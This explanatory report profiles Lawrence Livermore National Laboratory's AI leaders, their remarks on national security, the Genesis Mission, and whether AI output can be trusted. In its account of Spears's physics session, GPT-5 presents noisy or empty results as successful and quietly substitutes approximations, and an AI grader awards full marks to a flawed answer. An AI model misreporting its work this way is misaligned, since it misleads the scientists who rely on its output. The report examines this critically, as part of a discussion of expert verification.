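# Leaders of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's AI work and their public statements

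## Who leads and speaks for Livermore's AI work?

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) is a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, and one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. It opened in 1952. It also runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and the National Ignition Facility, a laser the size of three football fields that produces nuclear fusion in tiny capsules of fuel. Its scientists have used AI on both for years. More recently, its leaders have begun to talk about AI on podcasts, at policy institutes, before state lawmakers and at events with AI companies. Three of them do most of this speaking: the director, Kim Budil; Brian Spears, a fusion scientist who built up the laboratory's AI effort; and Brian Giera, who directs its Data Science Institute.

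### A weapons laboratory without weapons tests

LLNL answers to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The Congressional Research Service, in *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, describes the NNSA as a semiautonomous agency within the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons stockpile, works against nuclear proliferation and supplies the Navy's reactors. A company called Lawrence Livermore National Security runs the laboratory for the government under contract, and LLNL's annual report for fiscal 2025 lists the University of California, Bechtel, BWXT Technologies and Amentum as the organisations that manage it. The laboratory's director is also president of that company, and so speaks both as a scientific adviser to the government and as the head of one of its contractors.

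The United States has not set off a nuclear test explosion since 1992. The directors of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia must still tell the president each year whether the weapons are safe, secure and effective. They must also judge whether confidence in the stockpile can last without a test, as the LLNL director's official biography, *Kimberly S. Budil, Ph.D.* (2022), explains. Instead of testing, they rely on computer simulations checked against smaller experiments and old test data, an approach called stockpile stewardship.

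People in that position had clear reasons to take up AI early. A detailed physics simulation can occupy a supercomputer for a long time, and big laser experiments are expensive and rare. A neural network trained on thousands of simulations can give an approximate answer almost immediately, and researchers can then correct it with data from the few real experiments.

### How much of the money is for weapons?

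LLNL reports a fiscal 2025 portfolio of $3.706 billion. Weapons accounted for $2.384 billion, or 64%. The Department of Energy's science and energy offices supplied $394 million, the Pentagon $380 million and nonproliferation programmes $267 million. Site security and a few small customers made up the rest.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group critical of nuclear weapons work, puts the share much higher, at roughly 89% of the fiscal 2027 budget request. Both figures are right, but they are shares of different totals. The group's budget analysis, *Huge Increase for “Modernizing” Nuclear Weapons Production; Science Budget Slashed*, counts only money from the Department of Energy. So do the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026), which list $2.837 billion for weapons out of a requested $3.204 billion. For fiscal 2025, the tables list $2.405 billion for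 weapons, close to LLNL's own number, but out of a total of only $2.815 billion, or 85%.

Most of the gap between 64% and 89% arises because the two percentages are based on different totals. The Department's tables leave out funding from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and non-federal customers, which came to about $486 million in 2025. They also leave out spending of money carried over from earlier years, which may explain part of the remaining gap. A smaller part comes from how security spending is classified. The Department counts site security and cybersecurity under weapons, while LLNL lists $175 million of safeguards and security separately. Adding that to weapons would raise LLNL's 64% to about 69%. The last three points or so reflect a change in priorities. The weapons request for 2027 is 18% above the 2025 level, and money from the Department's science office would fall by about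 a third, from $56 million to $38 million.

Tri-Valley CAREs then argues that if nearly all the budget is for weapons, most of the AI work must be too. The total alone doesn't prove this, since AI work could be concentrated in the civilian tenth of the budget, but the individual budget lines are better evidence. In fiscal 2025 the weapons programme gave Livermore $297 million for simulation and computing, while the Department's civilian office for computing research gave it $3 million. Fusion received $433 million from the weapons side and $14 million from the civilian side. Even when someone from Livermore describes AI for open science, weapons funding very probably paid for the computer.

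### The director

Kim Budil became director on 2 March 2021, the thirteenth person and first woman in the post, as ANS Nuclear Cafe reported in *Kim Budil selected as director of Lawrence Livermore Lab* (2021). She studied physics at the University of Illinois at Chicago, took a doctorate in applied science at the University of California, Davis, and specializes in high-power lasers and fusion. She later oversaw three national laboratories, including Livermore, for the University of California, and then ran the Livermore directorate responsible for the nuclear deterrent. She therefore comes to AI with experience of signing off on weapons rather than a background in computer science.

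Budil's favourite public theme is speed. In *Kim Budil*, an interview for *Scientific American*, Haelle (2026) asked her what needs to change in American science. Budil began with the pace of the work, now that the country is "no longer an uncontested leader" in every field it enters. Her other regular subject is fusion. She discussed it in June 2026 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), on an evening the organisers had framed around American competitiveness and energy security.

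Budil remains in office. LLNL's page on its AI work quoted her as director in October 2026, and no news of a successor had appeared by early December.

### Spears and the ignition forecast

Brian Spears trained as a mechanical engineer. According to MICDE's *Brian Spears*, a speaker biography from a computational science institute at the University of Michigan, his doctorate at Berkeley dealt with topological methods for high-dimensional dynamical systems. These methods describe the overall shape of a system's behaviour when it has too many variables to plot. At Livermore he became deputy for modelling in the fusion programme. He talks about a wider range of topics than Budil does. In an hour on the podcast Eye on A.I. (2024), he discussed fusion, competition with China, AI ethics, the difficulty of recruiting AI staff, and quantum computing.

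His reputation rests largely on cognitive simulation, LLNL's name for combining AI models with physics simulations and experimental data to improve predictions. The best-known case is the fusion experiment of 5 December 2022. The facility's 192 laser beams make a millimetre-sized diamond capsule collapse. The capsule holds deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse if the collapse is fast and even enough. LLNL uses "ignition" to mean that the fusion reactions release more energy than the laser delivered.

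Physics codes alone are poor at forecasting this, because real capsules have small flaws and real laser pulses are slightly uneven, and nobody can measure all of these imperfections beforehand. Spears's team first ran many simulations of how heat and matter move during the collapse, and trained a deep neural network on the results until it could stand in for the code. They then used Bayesian statistics, which revise a range of possible explanations in the light of data, to work out which hidden flaws would best account for the instrument readings from past shots. Finally, they assumed the new design would have similar flaws and calculated a range of possible energy yields and how likely each was, where a single simulation would have given one number. The probability of ignition is the total probability of the yields above the threshold.

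LLNL first published the forecast as a 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the design it had fired in August 2021, which held the previous record. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* dated the forecast to the week before the shot. The abstract for a talk at Imperial College London, *Predicting fusion ignition*, gave the same timing and put the odds at "around 50%". In the shot, the capsule released 3.15 megajoules from 2.1 megajoules of laser light.

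*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025), published in *Science*, gives a probability greater than 70%, which is higher than the figure LLNL published earlier. Both accounts describe a prediction from before the shot. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what the team expected at the time, because it was published first and the Imperial abstract matches it.

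A 50% forecast is not very impressive on its own, since a coin toss would have done as well on a single shot. The comparison with 2021 is better evidence, because the model roughly tripled the odds for the new design before anyone had fired it, and the new design worked. But this is only one success, and the team had a long run of closely related shots to learn from. That is a reason for caution when LLNL's leaders apply the lesson to problems with less data.

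### AI3, and who runs it now

LLNL set up the AI Innovation Incubator, or AI3, in December 2021, according to AIwire's *LLNL Launches AI Innovation Incubator (AI3)* (2021). Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, identified Spears as AI3's director at the launch. AI3 is a hub for partnerships, and its founding plans don't include a large research staff. It began with memoranda of understanding with Google, IBM and NVIDIA. LLNL also moved several existing projects under the new name: work with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD on AI for the El Capitan supercomputer, and projects with the AI hardware makers SambaNova and Cerebras and with Aerotech, which makes precision motion equipment.

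LLNL launched AI3 because "most work advancing AI is outside the Lab," as it wrote on AI3's website, and its scientists had to engage with the people doing that work. Livermore could offer data from unusual experiments and hard scientific problems that already had funding, while the companies had the hardware and the methods. In the launch announcement, which R&D World carried, LLNL promised that advances made through AI3 would feed back into national security work. AI3 is also meant to give the laboratory a common plan for where to invest in AI. LLNL later reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

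Spears no longer runs AI3, though some of his biographies still list him there. MICDE lists him as director of AI3 and of LLNL's AI efforts generally, next to the title of a talk on the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched only in November 2025. Spears is technical director of the mission, a Department of Energy effort to join AI, supercomputers, data and experiments across the national laboratories. Two biographies for 2026 events, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Brian Spears PhD* and the Krell Institute's *Brian Spears*, list the Genesis post as his current one and say that he "previously" led AI strategy at Livermore.

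Spears's newer biographies are the ones to trust, because Peer-Timo Bremer now has his old job as director of AI3. *A National Security AI Platform*, a set of slides Bremer presented in February 2026, lists Bremer in that role and Spears as technical director of Genesis. A 2025 version still listed Bremer as deputy director, so the handover happened between the two versions. Bremer also leads a group in LLNL's Center for Applied Scientific Computing.

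Spears remains on LLNL's technical staff, and he took two Livermore colleagues with him into the Genesis leadership, Jeff Hittinger as operations officer and Cameron Cornell as executive officer. His deputy, Rick Stevens, is from Argonne National Laboratory. Spears's new role affects how to read his remarks, because he used to speak for one weapons laboratory's AI plans and now speaks for, and has to promote, a programme that covers the whole Department.

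### The Data Science Institute

Brian Giera directs the Data Science Institute (DSI), which handles training, community and outreach in data science. DSI and AI3 also coordinate LLNL's AI work for Genesis. Giera's research is in manufacturing. In a recent project, a camera records a 3D printer as it builds a part, and an AI system measures each layer for small errors during printing. LLNL's team tried the system on a production-scale component too big for an ordinary CT scanner.

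In public, Giera mostly explains AI to people who have to make decisions about it. Giera wrote a short primer on AI for California's lawmakers with the deputy director, Cindy Gonzales, and their colleague Caspar Donnison. The Livermore Lab Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the laboratory, paid for the primer. Gonzales speaks on similar topics, mainly how AI systems work, where the risks come from and whether governance can keep up.

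Bhavya Kailkhura leads the institute's work on "Safe and Responsible AI". He does not head a large directorate, but his training is the closest to AI safety research of all the people here. For his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Syracuse University, he studied how to make reliable decisions when some of the data is corrupt or deliberately deceptive. He came to Livermore as an intern in 2015 and joined the permanent staff in 2018. In the LLNL profile *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, he distinguishes two sources of danger: adversaries who attack an AI system or poison its data, and ordinary users who misjudge where it is likely to fail. His group works with specialists in materials, explosives and biology to test models for both.

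### The people who control the computers and the research money

Lori Diachin has led the Computing directorate since 23 November 2026, after nearly six months as its acting head, according to an LLNL announcement that Targeted News Service carried. Her background is in applied mathematics and parallel computing, which splits one calculation across many processors. She earlier directed the Exascale Computing Project, which LLNL (2025) calls the largest computing project in the Department of Energy's history. The project was meant to prepare software and applications for machines that perform a billion billion calculations a second. In 2025 the directorate had about 1,400 staff, and Diachin was deputy to its then head, Bruce Hendrickson. She talks about supercomputing, with AI as one of its uses.

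Rob Neely heads Weapons Simulation and Computing, the programme that manages the NNSA's simulation funding at Livermore. The programme therefore has the most direct interest in whether AI can help with the stockpile.

Patricia Falcone, the deputy director for science and technology, is seldom part of the public conversation about AI, but her office guides how the laboratory spends its internal research funds. In LLNL's 2026 investment strategy, she made AI one of three priorities for that money, along with fusion and advanced materials, and wrote that she expects it to become "a foundational element in every facet of our Laboratory".

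## What do they say AI will do for national security?

Kim Budil and Brian Spears both argue that AI will let the United States deal with threats faster than its adversaries can create them. Budil made her fullest case in June 2026 at the OpenAI Forum, OpenAI's community of outside experts. She spoke alongside Los Alamos director Thom Mason, and Spears was one of the moderators. Spears had made his case there in December 2025, about three weeks after the White House launched the Genesis Mission.

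### Speed over size

In OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), Budil said the world was more dangerous and less stable than her colleagues had expected even ten years ago. The United States has long had the strongest military, but she doubted that this was the advantage it now needs most. She gave more weight to being "faster and smarter than your adversaries", by which she meant spotting a threat early, responding quickly, and continuing to function if it does damage. She said AI can help with this because it can speed up experiments and manufacturing as well as computing, and can consider more factors at once than a person can when planning.

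Her example was Ukraine, which has held off a much larger Russian force with cheap drones that it can redesign quickly. American defence programmes tend towards big, complicated systems that take a long time, and she cited the F-35 fighter as an example. She thought national laboratories could try new approaches at small scale and leave industry to expand the ones that work.

Ukraine is a good example of adaptability, but it has also needed artillery shells, air defence missiles and armoured vehicles in very large numbers, many of them from abroad, so it doesn't show that adaptability can replace mass. Livermore's own work also supports this, since most of its money goes to nuclear weapons, which take many years to develop and deter by sheer destructive power. Budil's argument makes most sense as a case for adding speed to a force that is already strong.

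### Less warning, and a greater need for resilience

Asked about surprise breakthroughs by an adversary, Budil listed three defences: a country can keep advancing so that it surprises others first, watch others for early signs, or make its own society harder to hurt. She expects watching for early signs to become less effective, because technology now changes so fast that the right warning is less likely to arrive in time.

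Mason gave the example of a country that wants new materials for hypersonic weapons. In the past, analysts could guess its purpose from the trail of related research it left. With AI, its scientists might skip much of that work. He concluded that American laboratories should push their own use of AI as hard as they can, because that is the best way to learn what others might do.

A weakness of that approach is that an American experiment can show only what is possible, not what China has done. If both countries reason as Mason does, each will treat its own fast progress as a sign of the other's, and both will speed up whether or not the rival is close behind.

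Resilience avoids this problem because it helps no matter who attacks or how. Budil said the attacks that could most quickly destabilise the country would hit water, food and other critical infrastructure rather than military systems. If the country could recover fast enough, an attacker would gain little. She applied this to engineered diseases in particular. An adversary has much less reason to release one if it knows that the United States can produce a treatment within "days to weeks".

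Budil said such an attack has become easy, calling the barrier to entry in biology "essentially zero". She said that it doesn't take a large industrial plant, that much of the equipment is sold commercially, and that the work is easy to hide because the same methods serve medicine and weapons. Her points about equipment and secrecy are convincing, but "essentially zero" overstates how easy it is to make a weapon that works. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it lacked the necessary skill, and its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. Budil's better point is that people can now gain knowledge much faster, which would lower the skill barrier too, though probably not to zero.

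### Can Livermore design a treatment in weeks?

Budil has said that Livermore is already much faster at the defensive side. In a talk to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, she said that developing a new drug typically takes about a decade and that some 90% of candidates fail. Livermore's combination of computation and experimental platforms had "dramatically" shortened that time, she said, according to NTI's account of the talk, *Inside the Lab Powering U.S. National Security*.

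Spears gave a more specific example in his forum talk, which appears in OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025). The Defense Department was worried about sending forces into places where disease might disable them, and asked how fast Livermore could work. The team took antibodies against the original SARS virus and used supercomputers to redesign them for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes covid-19. It also wanted the antibodies to bind to ten versions of the virus that might evolve later. The computation took two to three weeks. Spears said some of the predicted versions had since appeared, and the antibodies worked against them and were in clinical trials.

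The published record suggests that he conflated two projects. In 2020 Thomas Desautels and colleagues at Livermore did start from SARS antibodies, and their calculations took 22 days. But that paper reported computer predictions, with no proof that the antibodies worked. The strong results came from a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against Omicron*, which Desautels also led. The team started from an antibody that already targeted SARS-CoV-2 and was the parent of one of the two antibodies in AstraZeneca's drug Evusheld. The Omicron variant could evade it. The redesigned antibody worked against Omicron and several later variants, and it protected mice.

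The evidence supports the central claim that Livermore can quickly redesign an antibody by computer and get one that works in animals. The *Nature* paper doesn't cover trials in people, and the research started from a very good antibody that drug developers already understood well. Such an antibody might not exist for an unfamiliar pathogen. Somebody also has to manufacture the redesigned antibody and test its safety. "Days to weeks" is a realistic estimate for the computation, but completing the whole response that quickly is still an ambition.

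### Where Livermore itself is behind

In the OpenAI discussion, Budil worried most about the pace of change at her own laboratory. Livermore is changing very fast, she said, "and it's still too slow". The moderators had asked about the AI overhang, their name for the gap between what AI can already do and what institutions have adopted. She said the gap varies in size across the laboratory.

Researchers are the furthest ahead in using AI. They try each new tool, and others can learn from them. The staff who work on weapons and other missions are more cautious because their mistakes have serious consequences. Livermore has usually let them adopt new technology at their own pace. Budil no longer thinks that works and wants to push them to move faster.

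She was more worried about equipment. Livermore's large experimental facilities hold a lot of data, but often not in a place or format that AI can use at scale. Software can't yet control much of the apparatus, which rules out automated experiments. Security makes this worse because Livermore buys advanced machines for classified work and then, she said, "we take all the smart parts out of them that talk". Sometimes staff can't get the data off a machine at all.

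Support functions are furthest behind in using AI. Budil said the people there were very enthusiastic but had "zero knowledge of what's possible". She thinks the unused potential is largest there because their systems are like those of any large organisation, so most of the tools already exist. This lag also slows everyone else. She wants to spend less on maintaining old systems and more on computing for researchers.

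Mason, by contrast, expected companies to sell laboratories good AI tools for finance, personnel and maintenance, because every large employer wants them. He thought weapons work would be harder because it has no commercial market, classification rules get in the way, and the staff are cautious for good reason. The two views are compatible, since the gap may be widest in the offices, where money and training could close it fairly soon, but hardest to close in the weapons programmes.

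Budil granted that there were good reasons for the weapons staff's careful culture, but said it was "not really fit for purpose in this environment". She left open how Livermore could build methods that people trust and that also keep up with the threat. It is hard to say how far anyone should push the staff, because a wrong judgement about a warhead could go unnoticed for years if nobody will detonate one to check.

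### How her message changed in a year

Budil had sounded more relaxed a year earlier, in June 2025, when she talked to a reporter at an AI conference in Washington for Scripps News' *How AI is playing a major role in national security*. She said that AI was "starting to inform almost everything that we do" and described three uses in science. It could learn from whole datasets, which people had previously reduced to a few numbers. It could run an experiment, analyse the results on the spot and choose the next one. It could also break up the usual sequence of designing, engineering and making a product, so that what a 3D printer can do might lead to a design nobody had thought of. She expected this last change to happen over the next decade.

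By 2026 she was talking mostly about obstacles. She had looked forward to automated experiments in 2025, but now cited them as an example of something Livermore's equipment couldn't yet support. Her view of security had also shifted. In 2025 she presented Livermore's closed networks as attractive to AI companies, which could worry less there about their technology leaking, but in 2026 she cited classified systems as a reason Livermore was slow.

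Some of this reflects the questions Budil was asked. Scripps asked how AI helps the laboratory, while the forum's moderators asked about threats and the overhang. But when the moderators asked for the biggest threat, she chose to talk about her institution's pace. Her view on misuse barely changed. In both years she said that her experts should think early about how an adversary could misuse AI, and that limits should follow where they find a real danger. In 2025 she presented this as an alternative to "regulating up front".

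### The race with China

In the OpenAI talk, Spears called China the only capable competitor in AI and said it had openly declared its intention to "dominate the US in AI by 2030". He thinks the United States has to win for the sake of its economy, its security and the Western-led international order.

He has the date right, but "dominate the US" is his own wording. In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan for the country's AI theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level by 2030. China would then be the world's main centre of AI innovation, or one of the main centres, depending on the translation. This is a plan to lead, and if it succeeded the United States would presumably come second, but the stated goal is a position in science and industry. Describing it as a plan against one opponent makes the case for a race sound more settled than it does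 in the document.

Supercomputing, Livermore's own speciality, provides better support for Spears. The Department of Energy led the field for years, but China recently overtook it in conventional machines for modelling and simulation, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

Spears defines winning as "innovation overmatch," the ability to produce solutions and counter threats in any area of technology so quickly that adversaries can't keep up. He said that an AI breakthrough alone wouldn't provide this. Even if OpenAI had reached superintelligence that day, he said, nothing would change for the country without computers, experiments and factories ready to use it. This is Budil's concern about overhang, applied to the whole country.

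He also said that a system which gets faster, picks better ideas and uses them to find still better ones "just cannot be beaten". That goes too far, because China could build a similar system and in many fields has more factories to connect to it. Mason argued that a compounding lead is valuable, citing the Cold War, when the West pulled further ahead of the Soviet Union each year, but a lead compounds only while the other side improves more slowly.

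### How the Genesis loop works

The Genesis platform is Spears's plan for getting this speed. It would run the government's computers, experiments and production plants as one loop:

1. AI models propose hypotheses, perhaps millions of them.
2. Supercomputers simulate the ideas and select the promising ones. One AI agent decides which simulations to run and another sets them up. Others run them, write the code to analyse the output and report to the scientist.
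3. Experimental facilities test the survivors, and the results refine them further.
4. Production plants build the best designs, and machines inspect the parts as they make them.
5. Data from every stage goes back to the AI, which learns from it and proposes better ideas.

Today a scientist has many ideas, most of them bad, and each takes so long to test that the scientist has to gamble on one or two. Spears wants to test most of the ideas and put the money into the best. People would stay involved to think and make decisions.

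In his most concrete example, an AI agent monitors a part as a 3D printer builds it and detects a defect. The agent sends a description of the defect to a fast AI model that approximates a physics code, like the kind Spears's team built for the ignition forecast. That model calculates how the finished part would respond to, say, a shock wave. If the defect matters, the AI changes the next layer to compensate. The finished part still contains the defect but behaves correctly as a whole, so nobody has to restart the print.

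Spears said that Livermore could do this "almost today". Brian Giera's project already measures each layer for errors during printing, but correcting them is a bigger step. Every repaired part would differ a little from its drawing, and someone would have to accept it based on a model's calculation that the two errors cancel out. For a weapon component, that calculation would need very good evidence.

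The whole loop can go no faster than its slowest stage. Budil told Scripps News that the National Ignition Facility attempts a shot with a chance of ignition every three to four weeks, or about 15 a year. It can fire only a few at the highest energies, because they damage the laser. Generating more hypotheses doesn't increase the number of shots. AI can still help a great deal by choosing the 15 shots well, as the ignition forecast suggests, but this improves quality more than speed. Printing and automated chemistry should benefit sooner, because a machine can run many cheap trials.

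Spears acknowledged that data is another constraint. Researchers often keep results in a spreadsheet on a laptop, and only the lead scientist knows how the camera or cables were calibrated. Without those details, no one else can use the results. Experiments also tend to cluster around the questions that received funding, which leaves large gaps in the data. Genesis might therefore set aside 10% of facility time to collect data purely for training AI, which would be a sacrifice at machines where scientists already compete for time.

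### What Genesis had shown by late 2026

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of science, asked Spears what they should be able to say in 12 months. Spears said that Genesis "ought" to have hundreds to thousands of agents working together on complicated tasks. He said the agents should run for close to weeks at a time and control a whole facility or a network of facilities, whereas earlier systems controlled one piece of apparatus. This was more a target than a forecast, and the 12 months end in mid-December 2026.

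Early in the year Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs Genesis, promised FedScoop "quite a lot of results this year", including a first working version of the platform. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that by November the Department had unveiled the platform and about 15 federal agencies had joined, committing more than $5 billion. Companies had pledged $2.5 billion, much of it in computing and access to models. Around 70 organisations belonged to the mission's consortium, up from about 40 in July.

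The Department also announced its first 278 projects in July. According to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, universities lead 168, the Department's laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Livermore leads 10 and is a partner on 19. In October the Department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and a few smaller ones, bringing the first year's total to 297.

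These figures measure money and participation, not how many agents Genesis can run together or for how long. The October awards are better evidence of progress on the third part of Spears's target, the control of whole facilities. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) includes an award to a team under Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that will develop a shared AI platform to run particle accelerators autonomously. This is very close to what Spears described, but the Department was still paying for the platform's development two months before his deadline.

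The programme's breadth may be part of the problem. Genesis has 26 official challenges, from fusion to water supply, as well as the platform. IFP pointed out that the Manhattan Project, to which the White House compares Genesis, had one goal. It advised the Department to decide whether the platform or the challenges come first, pick fewer challenges and set targets that Congress can measure. "Innovation overmatch" would benefit from a measurable target too, since Spears has not said what speed would count as achieving it.

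### Is Genesis taking money from other science?

Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis was "limited by funding". Both chambers of Congress had turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion to fund a new AI and quantum office, which would have supported Genesis. A Senate draft included up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The laboratories are working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

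Genesis has little new money, and critics suspect that the Department is paying for it out of other research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), an interview with Gil by the American Institute of Physics, covers concerns about the rest of the Department's science budget. IFP found that most of the funding for the early awards came from the Department's regular budget, including money that laboratories set aside for their own research. A 2025 law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the NNSA. Part of the regular money went to projects that the Department's Office of Science was already funding, for which Genesis is largely a new label. Other research lost money only where funds moved to new projects. The size of each share remains unclear, even from the national totals.

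The critics' case is stronger for 2027. On the day the Department announced its 278 projects, the White House's senior science adviser said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). AIP reported that the administration requested more research money for only one science division within the Office of Science, fusion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of federal research and can't substitute for other agencies' work.

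This threatens Livermore less than most laboratories, because the weapons budget pays for most of its computing and fusion research. But Spears's loop depends on science from well outside Livermore. IFP noted that AI can't help much in fields that lack good data or instruments, and those fields still need ordinary grants to produce them. If Genesis grows while that research shrinks, the AI will have less data to learn from.

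## When do they say AI can be trusted?

All the plans for faster research depend on people being able to rely on an AI model's output. Livermore's leaders broadly agree that someone must first check that output against physics or an experiment, and that a person must answer for the decision. "Ultimately, the buck has to stop with the human," Lori Diachin said on the laboratory's podcast, as quoted in LLNL's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*.

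In Big Ideas Lab's episode *Genesis Mission* (2026), Diachin explained that a language model predicts what is likely to come next in a sequence of words or code. It is often right, but it may lack context that the user has in mind and never typed. She thinks people who understand this are better at guessing where the errors and biases will be, which is one reason she wants all 9,500 or so employees to learn the basics.

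At the OpenAI Forum in June 2026, a laboratory director, either Kim Budil or Thom Mason of Los Alamos (OpenAI's transcript doesn't make clear which), explained why AI makes checking more important. Even with conventional simulations, the speaker said, "we don't actually believe what our modeling and simulation tells us" without further proof. The laboratories verify that the computer has solved the equations correctly, and validate the answer by comparing it with reality. A conventional physics code starts from known equations, so a physicist who sees an odd result can work back through the steps. Nobody can yet do this properly with a large neural network, so comparing its results with real measurements matters more.

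How much people can check an AI's work depends on what the AI is doing. When a neural network replaces a physics code, as in the ignition forecast, people can only test its predictions against data or the original code. If a language model writes a physics program instead, people can read the program line by line, even if they don't understand the model that wrote it. Brian Spears has published an example of a program written this way, and it is a good test of how well an expert's checking works.

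### Spears's two physics problems

In 2024, Spears first tried one of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He told the OpenAI audience in December 2025 that he had asked it what would happen to a stainless steel bar under a pressure of one megabar, about a million times atmospheric pressure. The answer covered shock waves, heating, permanent deformation and possible fracture, which was roughly what he'd expect from Wikipedia.

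He then made the problem harder in stages. He asked for a plot of the compression along the bar, without supplying enough information to calculate it. The model filled in reasonable values for density, stiffness and strength and solved the problem as an undergraduate would, although the plot was a little wrong. Next he asked about a shock so strong that the hot metal radiates and changes the material ahead of it, and got the sort of rough solution he would expect from a graduate student. Finally he dropped the simplifying assumptions and asked for the full problem in three dimensions. The model wrote out the governing equations and recommended HYDRA, an export-controlled Livermore code that had taken Spears three years to learn.

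It could go no further because it couldn't run HYDRA. At the professional level, it described a sensible method but produced no result to check. The grades were also Spears's own, based on his experience.

By 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro could write and run code. Spears described his session with it in his chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). In a fusion capsule, a small hot spot in the centre has to set fire to the colder and much denser fuel around it. Spears wanted to know how the density should rise between the two for the burning to spread fastest. He kept the model simple by assuming that the fuel doesn't move. The temperature changes only because heat conducts through the fuel, alpha particles (helium nuclei from the fusion reactions) deposit energy in it, and radiation carries energy away. The density in the transition region follows a curve:

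ρ = ρ₀ + s·d + c·d²

Here ρ₀ is the density of the hot spot, d is the distance from its edge, s is the slope and c is the curvature. Spears expected a compromise between a gentle rise, which would let heat enter the fuel easily but might let the wave die out, and a steep rise, which would take more energy to get going.

GPT-5 set up the equations with little help and wrote the program in minutes, which Spears thought would have taken him a few working days. The results were much worse. Some were noise and some were empty, but they came with text describing them as successful. In some runs no wave started, and in others all the fuel exploded at once. Spears spent hours finding the narrow range of conditions in which the shape of the density curve mattered. Whenever he pointed out a fault, GPT-5 suggested a good fix. The final map of wave speeds had a clear ridge where the density rises gently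 at first and then steeply.

Spears then asked GPT-5 for a theory to explain the ridge, partly to make sure he "had not been fooled". GPT-5's theory was that alpha particles should come to rest about where the wave front is forming. They overshoot if the fuel is not dense enough and stop behind the front if it is too dense. The best density multiplied by the distance to the front should therefore roughly equal the alpha particles' range, measured as mass per unit area. A curve based on this rule and a similar one for heat conduction ran close to the ridge, and Spears took the match as a good sign.

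He estimated that six hours had replaced six person-months, "a compression of about a factor of 1000". Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, so the factor is closer to 160. That would still save a lot of time if the result is right.

### Did his check work?

The theory is a weaker check than it looks, because the same AI model produced it after the ridge appeared. A bigger doubt comes from what Spears calls the complete program behind the map, printed at the end of his chapter. The text describes a calculation of how far the alpha particles travel, but in the printed program they deposit all their energy where they are born, and the function for their range is never used. Radiation losses come out at practically zero, apparently because the program applies a constant meant for particle density to mass density.

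Spears may have printed the wrong version. But if this program did produce the map, the alpha particles' range played no part in the ridge, and the match with the theory can't confirm the explanation. Spears, an expert who was looking for this kind of problem, would also have missed it. He warned in the chapter that the model "silently swaps out detailed numerical solves for approximations" and that users must be expert enough to notice.

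Little was at stake this time, because Spears meant the simple model as a starting point for full HYDRA simulations, which include the missing physics. But the example suggests that having one good scientist work with the AI may not be enough, and that someone outside the session should also read the code.

### Have the models become better judges?

Spears told the forum that GPT-5 was like a "semi-Nobel laureate" at handling physical concepts but "really terrible at evaluating the result it just got". He hoped the next version would do better, but he doesn't appear to have said publicly since then whether it did. The abstract of his 2026 talk, *The Genesis Mission*, lists the risks AI brings for young scientists as a topic but doesn't mention this weakness.

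Los Alamos and NVIDIA have tested newer models on the same field of physics. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 250 questions about laser fusion for 22 models, which had no internet access. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 69 out of 100 overall but only 59 on numerical problems. Depending on the model, 58% to 71% of the numerical answers contained a critical error, such as a wrong equation or unit. Stronger models are now available, and the best of them probably make fewer such errors.

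The grading is closer to Spears's complaint, because the graders were also AI models. In one case, a grader gave full marks to an answer in which the other two had found a critical physics error. The team used the middle score, so that grader's mistake didn't affect the result. The team also checked 30 of the graders' judgements by hand and agreed with all of them. Several models checking each other may catch much of what one misses, but Radha and colleagues still concluded that experts must approve the physics.

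It is less clear where those experts will come from. Mason said in June that people learn physics only "by doing the damn problems", and students may stop doing them if AI can solve them all. An astronomer from Berkeley had raised a similar worry with Spears in December. Spears said he had learned to recognise a wrong answer by setting up simulations himself for years. Children still learn arithmetic although adults seldom do it by hand, and he suspected that physicists would need some equivalent. He said he didn't know what it should be.

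### "An answer in the back of the book"

At the December event, a student asked how Genesis would evaluate safety, fairness and bias. She mentioned research in which AI had designed bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Spears replied that the Department of Energy already makes dangerous decisions about nuclear and biological work, and that its overlapping safeguards, which include policies, physical barriers and cybersecurity, "are all going to remain in place". He added that his wife works at Livermore and that their family and friends live nearby.

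He said that scientists deliberately bias their models towards what they believe is true. Science has "an answer in the back of the book", he said, so they can run an experiment to check the model and correct it if they are wrong.

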